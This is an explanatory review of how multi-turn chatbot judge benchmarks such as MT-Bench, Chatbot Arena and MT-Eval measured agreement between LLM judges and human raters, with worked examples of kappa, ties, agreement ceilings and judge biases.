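# Multi-turn chat judge benchmarks and what their human agreement studies measured

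## How a judge of conversations is checked against people

Chatbot developers want to know whether people find the conversations good, but paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Many developers instead use a second language model, called a judge, to score or compare the chatbot's replies or whole conversations. This practice became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, that a strong model's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions, matched people's verdicts about as often as people matched one another. In January 2025, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) called it the standard approach in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*.

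A judge's score is useful to a developer only to the extent that it matches the ratings people would have given. To check this, researchers collect human ratings of some conversations, run the judge on the same conversations, and compute how well the two sets of ratings agree. The result depends on whose conversations they were, what exactly people rated, and which statistic the researchers chose.

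### One conversation and two ways to grade it

In an invented example, a tenant tells a chatbot that she is moving out after six years and that her landlord is keeping her deposit to pay for repainting. She asks whether he may do this. The chatbot replies that landlords can usually deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, and that the rules vary by place. She then asks for a letter to send him. The chatbot writes a courteous letter that doesn't mention that she lived there for six years.

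A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply, so this conversation has two. A session is the whole conversation. The history before each reply is everything written so far, including the user's latest message. Because the same history can lead to different replies, *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats a chatbot as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each reply after each history. A developer who retrains the model or rewrites its standing instructions has a new policy, even if the product keeps its name.

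The judge is a language model too. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as taking in the material to evaluate and some context, usually a prompt with instructions, and producing an evaluation, which may be a score, a choice or a label. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer or session, usually from 1 to 10. The tenant's letter might get a 6. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or sessions, or declares a tie. The tenant's letter would probably lose to one that cites the six years.

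Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of chatbots grows, since ten chatbots already make 45 pairs. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that these scores may miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. Researchers can turn separate scores into a pairwise result by counting the answer with the higher score as the winner.

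### Agreement and chance

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two raters who toss coins between "good" and "bad" will agree half the time, and two who almost always say "good" will agree far more often, even without reading anything closely.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes this into account:

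kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two raters give each verdict, then adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree only as often as they would by guessing at their usual rates, and a negative kappa means they agree less often than that.

Suppose a judge and a person rate the same 200 sessions, and each calls 90% of them good. By chance both would say "good" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sessions and "bad" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. These are the counts behind it:

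| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Judge: bad | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The person disliked 20 sessions, and the judge rated only five of those as bad. A judge that called every session good would agree with this person 90% of the time, more than the first judge's 85%, but its kappa would be zero.

Judges that agree with people at nearly the same rate can differ greatly in quality. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators each labelled 30 chatbot responses as breaking a given rule or not. They matched the judge 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%, roughly what one would expect when both labels are common. The annotators matched one another 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Without this comparison between annotators,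 it would be hard to tell whether 0.71 is good, because no judge can consistently match people who disagree with one another.

Some researchers criticise kappa because it can be low even when evaluators usually agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators sort 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all randomised individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues regard this as a paradox and recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88 on the same data.

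For judges of chatbots, that advice seems wrong, or at least too general. On the 200 invented sessions, AC1 is 0.82, but the judge that calls everything good gets 0.89. A developer who used AC1 to choose a judge for finding bad sessions would therefore pick the one that finds none. Kappa ranks the two judges correctly, but its value depends on how common bad sessions are. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) concludes that one can compare kappas between studies only in broad terms. If a study reports the four counts, its readers don't have to choose a coefficient.

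### Correlation and the judge that is always too kind

With scores from 1 to 10, exact matches are rarer and near misses matter, so researchers often report a correlation instead. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely a plot of the judge's scores against people's scores follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it is 1 whenever the judge orders the sessions as people do, regardless of the gaps between scores.

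A constant offset changes neither coefficient. Say people give five sessions the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both correlations are 1, but the agreement rate is zero and kappa is slightly negative. The judge bias is the average of judge score minus human score over one policy's sessions, and here it is +2 points.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, checked how much the choice of statistic matters in practice. They had 54 language models score 1,994 answers against known correct answers, and three human experts scored the same material. Of the 54 judges, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts. Only 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the range the experts reached with one another. The other nine looked fine by correlation and fell short on agreement. (These were single factual answers, an easier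 thing to agree about than the tenant's letter.)

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning under German law, uses correlation, kappa on the pass-or-fail decision, and mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's grade and the human one. Correlation alone isn't enough because a judge can rank the exam papers almost perfectly and still fail students whom a human examiner would pass.

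### A reply, a session and a ranking

Researchers can test a judge on single replies, on whole sessions, or on the chatbot ranking its verdicts produce. A judge that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another.

Someone who reads only the tenant's second message and the letter will probably like the letter, but someone who reads the whole session will notice that the letter's best argument is missing. Researchers on dialogue systems were collecting ratings of both single responses and whole conversations before language models were used as judges. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a bot for six messages a side, marked each of its responses as engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end scored the bot from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. In a pairwise version, workers read two separate conversations and chose which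 speaker they would prefer for a long talk.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that averaged turn ratings correlated reasonably well with the session ratings of outside readers, but not with those of the people who had held the conversation. The paper's explanation is that readers could go back over the text, while users of a spoken system may forget what happened earlier. Turns late in the conversation also counted for more. Because the correlation depended on who rated the session, a judge that agrees with readers of transcripts may still be a poor guide to whether the user was satisfied.

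A ranking pools many verdicts, so a judge that is often wrong about individual replies can still get the order right if its mistakes fall evenly on all the chatbots, because they then tend to cancel. But if the mistakes favour one chatbot, more verdicts only make the wrong order look more certain. For this reason, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) objected in *JuStRank* to testing judges on collections of responses without regard to which system wrote each one.

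Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared judges with people on both individual verdicts and overall rankings, using the same contests. They had five judges re-decide 4,000 single-turn contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a request to two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better reply. The median kappa between a judge's verdicts and the human votes was only 0.22. They then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 36 pairs of chatbots, the two best judges each ordered two differently from people, and the worst ordered fifteen differently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the two best, although its kappa on individual contests was just 0.30.

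Variation among voters probably explains some of that low kappa. Each contest has only one user's vote, and another user might well have voted the other way. Pooling the votes averages out this variation, which improves the ranking but not the agreement on individual contests.

High agreement with people on how systems rank can also make a judge look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which concerns search systems, points out that high correlation between rankings is easier to reach when the systems are many and varied in quality, since almost any judge can tell a very weak system from a very strong one. A developer choosing between last month's chatbot and this month's is usually comparing two systems of similar quality, which are harder to tell apart.

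### Sessions that nobody has had

That developer faces the practical problem behind all these statistics. The old chatbot, or policy, has been in use for months, and its sessions with real users have been logged. People have rated a few hundred of these logged sessions, and a judge agrees well with their ratings. Before releasing a new policy, the developer would like to know how people would rate its sessions. Using data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would do is called off-policy evaluation.

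This is hard for conversations because users respond to what they read. Li and colleagues treat the user's next message as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the history and the model's latest reply. Suppose the new chatbot answers the tenant's opening message by asking where she lives and whether the walls were damaged. The log contains her next message, the request for a letter, but she wrote that in response to the old chatbot. In reply to the new one, she might have admitted to a hole behind the door, and the conversation might have turned to what a repair costs. That session is a counterfactual session, meaning one that a different policy would have had and in which no real user has taken part.

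Developers can produce something for the judge to read in its place by using either scripted user turns or a simulated user. Scripted user turns are messages written in advance that stay the same whatever the assistant says. The earlier assistant replies in the transcript can then be a reference history (also called golden context), which the benchmark supplies, or a self-generated history, which the tested model wrote itself. With a script, the tenant requests her letter even if the chatbot has just asked her a question. A simulated user, which is a language model playing the tenant, can answer whatever the new chatbot asks, but it has to guess what she would say.

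Even with a perfect transcript of the new session, the judge's accuracy would be in doubt, because it has only been checked against human ratings of the old chatbot's sessions. The new chatbot may write longer and warmer letters, for example, and the judge may rate those higher than tenants would. The judge bias would then be larger for the new policy than for the old, and the developer would see an improvement that users would not. This could happen even if the agreement study were flawless. The developer needs to know how much a judge's agreement with people on logged sessions reveals about how people would rate the counterfactual ones.

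## MT-Bench and its 2023 study of agreement with human voters

MT-Bench was released with about 3,000 human votes. Zheng and colleagues concluded from these votes in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The finding that GPT-4 matched the human agreement rate is fairly reliable, but the 80% figure is less so, because it excludes about a third of the comparisons and averages over models of very different quality.

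### Eighty questions, six models and 58 voters

Zheng and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM subjects, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has two scripted user turns, the second following up on the first, and the chatbot writes its own reply in between. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks which x makes the function zero. Since f(2) is zero, a correct answer to the first part also gives the answer to the second.

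Six models answered all the questions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Claude-v1 from Anthropic were commercial. The other three, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, were much smaller. LLaMA-13B had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers made Vicuna-13B by training LLaMA-13B further on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Six models make 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each give 2,400 possible comparisons.

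The voters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions. A voter saw the first message with replies from two anonymous models and picked the better reply or declared a tie. The second turn then appeared, and the voter chose again. For some questions, such as those in maths and reasoning, voters could also look at a reference solution. Their instructions closely followed the judge's prompt, but also asked them to use the tie button sparingly. Voters earned $20 for 20 questions, which the researchers put at about $35 an hour. That implies roughly 100 seconds per question to read four replies and vote twice, which is enough time to form a preference but not to check much code.

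The first vote was about one reply to one message, and the second was about the next reply, with the earlier exchange in view. Neither was a rating of the whole session, so the evidence on conversations, as opposed to single answers, comes entirely from second replies.

The researchers first had GPT-4 judge those second replies with the two turns in separate prompts, but it had trouble finding the right earlier reply. In one case the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan "for your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it wrote a plan for that. Assistant B's was the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 took the user to mean the *Mona Lisa* and marked A down. "Your second example" refers to something different in each conversation, so a judge has to match each follow-up to the right history.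 The researchers then put both full conversations into a single prompt, one after the other, and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question. They say this greatly reduced the problem, though they don't give a rate.

### What happens to the 85% when ties count

Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 twice on each comparison, swapping the order of the two models' answers. A model won only if GPT-4 preferred its answer both times. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie.

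"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" calculates the agreement rate in two ways. The first includes every verdict, so a rater has three options and random guessing gives 33% agreement. The second includes only comparisons in which both raters picked a winner, so guessing gives 50%. The corrected figures below use the kappa formula, but with these two chance levels instead of ones based on how often each rater gave each verdict.

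| | With ties | Corrected | Without ties | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 0.49 | 85% of 859 | 0.70 |
| People and people, first turn | 63% of 721 | 0.45 | 81% of 479 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and people, second turn | 66% of 1,325 | 0.49 | 85% of 864 | 0.70 |
| People and people, second turn | 67% of 707 | 0.51 | 82% of 474 | 0.64 |

The well-known claim of more than 80% comes from the comparisons without ties. On the first turn these are 859 of 1,343, or 64%. In the other 484, GPT-4 or the voter or both had a tie. If every comparison counts equally, the two agreement rates are enough to work out roughly what happened in all 1,343:

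| GPT-4 and a voter, first turn | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 730 | 54% |
| Opposite winners | 129 | 10% |
| Both a tie | 156 | 12% |
| A winner for one, a tie for the other | 328 | 24% |

GPT-4 and the human voters rarely picked opposite winners. Far more often, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Such disagreements hardly matter when comparing models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, but they matter a lot to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is any better than the old one.

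There is a reasonable case for leaving ties out, because a tie meant different things for voters and for GPT-4. A voter's tie meant that the two replies seemed equally good, and voters had instructions to avoid ties. GPT-4's ties include all the verdicts that flipped when the order of the replies changed. But the no-tie rate doesn't show how many comparisons a judge left undecided, and failing to decide can raise it. Claude-v1, tried as a judge on the first turn, agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, the same rate as GPT-4, but that figure covers only 648 of 1,341 comparisons. With ties included, its agreement was 54%.

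GPT-4 agrees with human voters about as often as they agree with each other, whether or not ties are counted. Its lead of three or four points without ties could well be luck in samples of this size, especially since the same voters and votes recur in many of the comparisons. With ties, it is slightly ahead on the first turn and slightly behind on the second. Agreement is much lower for both GPT-4 and the voters when ties are counted. After correcting for chance, it is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

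The 33% chance level assumes that "A", "B" and "tie" are equally common verdicts. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed the released votes using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for how often raters actually gave each verdict and works with any number of raters. They treated "A" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B". Only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons had two or more human votes. On those, the voters' alpha with one another was 0.478, and GPT-4's with the voters was 0.396. Both are far below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with the voters less than they agreed with one another, which the original rates don't suggest, and it isn't clear why. Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, reached 0.426 on the same votes.

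The famous agreement figure also comes from a different procedure than the one behind most MT-Bench scores. To score a model, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each reply separately from 1 to 10 and averaged the 160 grades. When they converted these grades into pairwise verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with people 60% of the time on the first turn and 59% on the second with ties counted, or about 0.4 when corrected for chance. Without ties, agreement was 85% and 84%. Grading replies separately produces more ties because two replies can easily get the same grade.

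### A ceiling made of one or two votes

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having better judgment. Zheng and colleagues explain this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among them is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. Its rate is higher because it voted with the majority, while one of the people did not. The rate of agreement between people is therefore too low a standard for a judge.

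As a better standard, the researchers calculated how often individual voters agreed with the majority verdict, which they call the upper bound on GPT-4's agreement with people. Without ties, the rate was 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second, and GPT-4 fell five or six points short. With ties, the rates were 81% and 83%, and GPT-4 fell 15 to 17 points short.

The trouble is that each voter belongs to the majority in question. Suppose two people vote on a comparison. If they agree, both match the majority. If they don't, there is no majority, and the researchers split the credit evenly, so each voter gets half. When two voters agree with probability *a*, their average match with the majority is therefore

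*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2

The formula also gives the right answer for votes of A, A and B: (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. For the four human agreement rates of 81%, 82%, 63% and 67%, it gives 90.5%, 91%, 81.5% and 83.5%, all within a point of the published ceilings. The ceiling is little more than the human agreement rate moved halfway to 100%, so it adds almost no information about how well an outside judge could do.

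On the first turn, GPT-4's 1,343 matches with individual votes were spread over 821 comparisons, or about 1.6 votes each, so the "majority" was often one person's vote.

The highest agreement with human votes that a judge could reach depends on how people's disagreements are spread across comparisons. If a very large number of people voted on every comparison, and any two of them agreed 82% of the time, as on the second turn without ties, the limit would be between 82% and 90%. It would be 90% if every comparison split voters 90 to 10, because a judge that always chose the majority's answer would match 90% of votes. It would be 82% if voters were unanimous on 64% of the comparisons and evenly divided on the other 36%. GPT-4's 85% may therefore be close to the best possible or several points short, and finding out would take many more votes on the same comparisons.

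The overlap between voter and majority probably also explains why, in Haldar and Hockenmaier's reanalysis, people have an accuracy of 82.7% against the majority vote and GPT-4 only 67.1%. People seem to have received credit for agreeing with their own votes. The human figure is almost the same as the published ceiling with ties, and GPT-4's is almost the same as its published agreement with the majority (67% and 68%).

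Agreement also depended on who voted. The researchers cast some of the votes themselves and reported them separately. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 92% of the time on the first turn, compared with 85% for the recruited voters. The 92% figure comes from only 201 comparisons, but the researchers wrote the judge's instructions, so they may well have shared more of its standards.

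### Close models and distant ones

The six models' scores ranged from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4 on the researchers' 1-to-10 scale, so many of the comparisons were easy. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties, it ranged from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. After correction for guessing, 70% agreement becomes 0.40. The overall figure of 85% averages across close and uneven pairs, and a different choice of models would have changed it.

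Agreement on very unequal pairs is also weak evidence that the judge has read the replies properly, because a judge that always picked the stronger model would score well on those pairs without reading anything. That strategy would work much less well on close pairs.

The no-tie rate also excludes more comparisons when the two models are close in quality, because a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 67.5% with Claude-v1.

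People probably disagree more on close pairs as well. The researchers didn't report how often people agreed with each other on each pair, so it's hard to know how much of the drop to 70% comes from the judge and how much from the difficulty of the choice. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should still expect agreement nearer 70% than 85%.

### Tests for bias

To test whether the order of the answers affects the verdict, the researchers called GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn question, which gave them 80 pairs of similar answers, and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases, favoured the first answer in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its inconsistency came from a bias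 toward the name "Assistant A".

This test was deliberately hard, and even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. GPT-4 could have declared a tie, but it tended to pick a winner. When it compared two lists of tips on Japanese business etiquette, it chose the first because it was "more detailed". When the lists were swapped, it chose the other one, now in first place, for the same reason.

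Swapping the order of the two answers left the verdict unchanged 86% of the time in maths and coding, but only 44% in STEM subjects, 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Judges were least consistent on open-ended questions, which most resemble ordinary conversation.

Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. A judge can evidently become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In another test, GPT-4 compared answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it called a wrong answer correct, though it could often solve the problem when asked separately. One question asked for the total cost of some books, which was $280. Given answers of $115 and $295, GPT-4 wrote out the right subtotals but added them up to $295. Telling it to solve the problem before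 grading reduced the failures to 6 of 20. Having it write its own answer in a separate step, and then showing it that answer as a reference, reduced them to 3.

GPT-4 preferred padded answers less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21.

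Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. A controlled experiment would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

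A later benchmark from an overlapping team showed a similar pattern. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and found that it ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. Combining GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the effect. The judge might favor its own outputs or a style that GPT models share. Either bias could put two closely matched models in the wrong order.

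### What dissenting voters did when they saw GPT-4's reasons

Whenever a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voting page showed the voter GPT-4's written explanation. The voter could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Voters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better.

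GPT-4's explanations may have improved people's judgments, but the experiment can't show it. Only people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw an explanation, so any change had to be towards GPT-4. Nobody who agreed with it saw an argument for the other side. A well-written defence of the wrong answer might have changed just as many minds. If 34% of the first-turn disagreements had become agreements, the agreement rate with ties included would have risen from 66% to about 78% without any change in the judge.

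Another study suggests how much seeing a model's opinion first can affect people's agreement with it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), people and GPT-4o labelled how well a passage supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. People agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch, and 72.1% of the time when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The two figures cover different sets of topics, 22 and 14, so some of the gap may come from the material. Even so, an agreement study is safer if its raters commit to a verdict before they see the judge's. The MT-Bench voters did this, and their original votes are the ones to use.

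### The check on Chatbot Arena

For the second half of the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 single-turn votes from about 30,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The voters came from 2,114 IP addresses. GPT-4 agreed with them 64% of the time counting ties and 87% excluding ties, or 0.46 and 0.74 after correcting for chance agreement. The 87% figure again covers 63% of the comparisons. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with voters only 54% and 53% of the time counting ties. Excluding ties, they reached 83% and 84%, but on even fewer comparisons than GPT-4.

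These votes have an advantage over the ones on MT-Bench because the voters had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted. But each contest received only one vote, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare with GPT-4's. Every contest in the sample was also a single exchange, so the result doesn't measure agreement on multi-turn conversations. The only 2023 evidence on that comes from the second-turn votes on MT-Bench.

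Agreement on more recent contests is much lower. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judge set-ups on English requests from the same website, using contests among 20 of its recent models. Kappa with the human votes ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers labelled 200 requests in English and French themselves, their own kappa was 0.2. The models were stronger and much closer in quality than those of 2023, so both people and judges had smaller differences to judge by. The studies handled ties and chance differently, which makes a direct comparison risky, but Han and Kim's median of 0.22 on Arena contests was also far below the 2023 figures.

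### Wrong answer keys and scores near the top

In March 2024 the chatbot company Inflection AI wrote in *Inflection-2.5*, its announcement of a new model, that nearly 25% of MT-Bench's reasoning, maths and coding examples had wrong reference solutions or questions with flawed premises. It released a corrected set. The company had an interest in the correction, because it found its own model's results on the corrected set more in line with other benchmarks.

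An independent check in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found even more errors in the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions. Fifteen of them (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. These errors matter because judges rely heavily on references when they can't answer the question themselves. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its pairwise judgements had a kappa of only 0.16 with those of human experts when it used its own answer as the reference. A reference written by a person restored much of the agreement.

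Wrong reference solutions could even have raised the 2023 agreement figures. Voters could consult a reference solution on some questions, and if GPT-4 had the same faulty one, both would have marked down the model that was right, which would have counted as agreement. Only a minority of the questions had reference solutions, so the effect on the overall rate was probably small, but it would be largest in the categories where correctness is clearest.

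MT-Bench has also become too easy for good models, so it separates few of them. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 of the top models of April 2024 and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, or 43 of 190, while human votes on Chatbot Arena separated 85.8%. Yet the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 89.9%, so a benchmark can rank models much as humans do without separating most pairs. The researchers were introducing a rival benchmark, which separated 87.4%, but they ran MT-Bench with its recommended settings.

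*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the leading models scored above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench. GPT-4 had already scored 8.99 in 2023, which left later models only about one point to gain. Scores are also crowded below the top models. When Lushtaku and colleagues ran several benchmarks on different sizes of Qwen3.5 models, MT-Bench was one of two that failed to separate the sizes cleanly.

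The judge has changed as well. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that companies update closed models without notice and eventually retire them, after which nobody can reproduce the old results. Their software runs MT-Bench with an open judge model that gives two scores from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, so its results aren't comparable with the published leaderboard. The 85% agreement figure doesn't apply to it either, because that was measured with the 2023 version of GPT-4, one set of prompts, and replies from six models that few developers would use now.

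## MT-Eval and MT-Bench-101, the longer benchmarks of early 2024

MT-Bench conversations stop after two turns, so the 2023 study couldn't show how well GPT-4 judges longer ones. Two benchmarks from early 2024, MT-Eval and MT-Bench-101, have more turns, and both papers compared GPT-4's ratings with people's. (A third, MT-Bench++, has 80 conversations of eight turns each.) For MT-Eval, people rated single replies from long conversations, and GPT-4's scores correlated moderately with theirs. For MT-Bench-101, people rated whole sessions and GPT-4 agreed with them 87% of the time, but the paper doesn't define when two scores on a 10-point scale counted as agreeing.

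### Four types of conversation

For *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked through logs of real chatbot conversations and sorted what users did into four types. In recollection, something from early in the conversation still matters many turns later, such as an instruction never to use commas. In expansion, the user makes several separate requests about one subject. In refinement, the user keeps adding to or changing an earlier request. In follow-up, the user asks about something in the last reply.

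In one refinement session, which starts with a story about a chef, the user asks for a summary, then asks for it to cover only the chef's quest, then to use at most 30 words, and then to take the chef's point of view. The user adds two more constraints before moving to a second task with six more instructions. For the follow-up conversations, the researchers added three questions to each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations.

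MT-Eval has 168 sessions and 1,170 turns, or about seven turns per session. The user turns are scripted, and in the main experiments each model continued from its own earlier replies. The last two columns of the table below show how well GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores.

| Type | Sessions | Turns | Scored by | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | 38 | 380 | Rules | – | – |
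| Expansion | 10 | 70 | GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Refinement | 40 | 480 | GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up | 80 | 240 | GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the four session types, so the ten expansion sessions count as much in total as the 40 refinement sessions.

Recollection is scored without a judge. In 28 of its sessions, the user gives a standing instruction in the first turn, and a program counts how many later replies obey it. In the other ten, the model sorts documents into 13 categories and is scored on accuracy. A program can check for commas more reliably than any judge, but it can't tell whether the reply is good. When a user who had banned commas asked whether the *Mona Lisa* was Leonardo's best-known work, a false answer without commas would have passed.

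For the other three types, GPT-4 writes a short rationale and then scores each reply with a whole number from 1 to 10. The published prompt contains the article under discussion, the reply with its word and sentence counts, and a numbered list of the user's constraints, but no transcript. It also includes an instruction to ignore earlier constraints that contradict later ones.

Reducing a conversation to a list of constraints can mislead the judge. In one session, the user asked for the adjectives and nouns in a paragraph, narrowed the list twice, had it sorted alphabetically, and then asked for a sentence using the remaining words. The model wrote a ten-word sentence, which GPT-4 scored 1 out of 10, partly because it didn't list the adjectives and nouns. Kwan and colleagues count this as a judging error. Someone reading the conversation in order would probably have understood that the user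 no longer wanted a list.

### What five graduate students rated

To check GPT-4's scores, the researchers had five graduate students rate 180 randomly chosen replies, 60 from each of the three types, using the same instructions as GPT-4. Averaged over the types, the students' ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.65 and a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with GPT-4's.

The students rated individual replies, so the check supports using GPT-4 to grade a reply late in a conversation, which MT-Bench couldn't test beyond the second turn. It doesn't show whether the average of a session's grades matches how people would rate the whole session.

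The correlations are also imprecise. A rough 95% interval for a correlation *r* on *n* items comes from converting it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting back. For the refinement Spearman of 0.52 on 60 replies, *z* is 0.576 ± 0.260, which gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.68. For follow-up's 0.64, the interval is 0.46 to 0.77. With so much overlap, there's little reason to think that GPT-4 graded follow-up replies better than refinement replies. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the formula treats the replies as independent, and all 60 expansion replies answer questions from the same ten sessions.

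Kwan and colleagues don't say whether each reply had one rater or five, and a correlation of 0.65 would be more impressive with one. Suppose any two students' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent. One student's ratings would then correlate at √0.6, or 0.77, with the average rating of a very large panel. If each reply had one rater, GPT-4's correlation with that panel would be about 0.65/0.77, or 0.84. If the researchers averaged five ratings per reply, it would be only about 0.69, because averaging would already have cancelled out most of the individual error.

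The only evidence of how well the students agreed is a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 from a trial on 20 other replies. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and the researchers don't explain how they calculated it for five, or whether a 7 and an 8 counted as a disagreement.

Kwan and colleagues point out that their average Spearman correlation is higher than those of other automatic methods on various writing tasks. That comparison doesn't show much, because a correlation depends on how much the replies vary in quality. On refinement, the weakest of MT-Eval's eleven models averaged 4.73 and the strongest 7.85. If the 60 replies came from all eleven, some of the correlation is due to the gap between weak and strong models, as in the MT-Bench study.

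### One message or many

MT-Eval's main finding is that most models do worse when a request is spread over several turns than when they get it in a single message. To test this, the researchers wrote single-message versions of the recollection, expansion and refinement requests. Llama-2-chat-13B averaged 7.55 on these versions and 5.47 in conversation, while GPT-3.5 averaged 8.07 and 7.23.

The finding is well supported for recollection, where rules scored both versions. For expansion and refinement, it depends on GPT-4 being equally strict with both versions, which the students' ratings can't confirm because they covered only replies from conversations. If GPT-4 was half a point harsher on those replies, the gap would look half a point too large, and seven of the eleven models fell by less than that on refinement.

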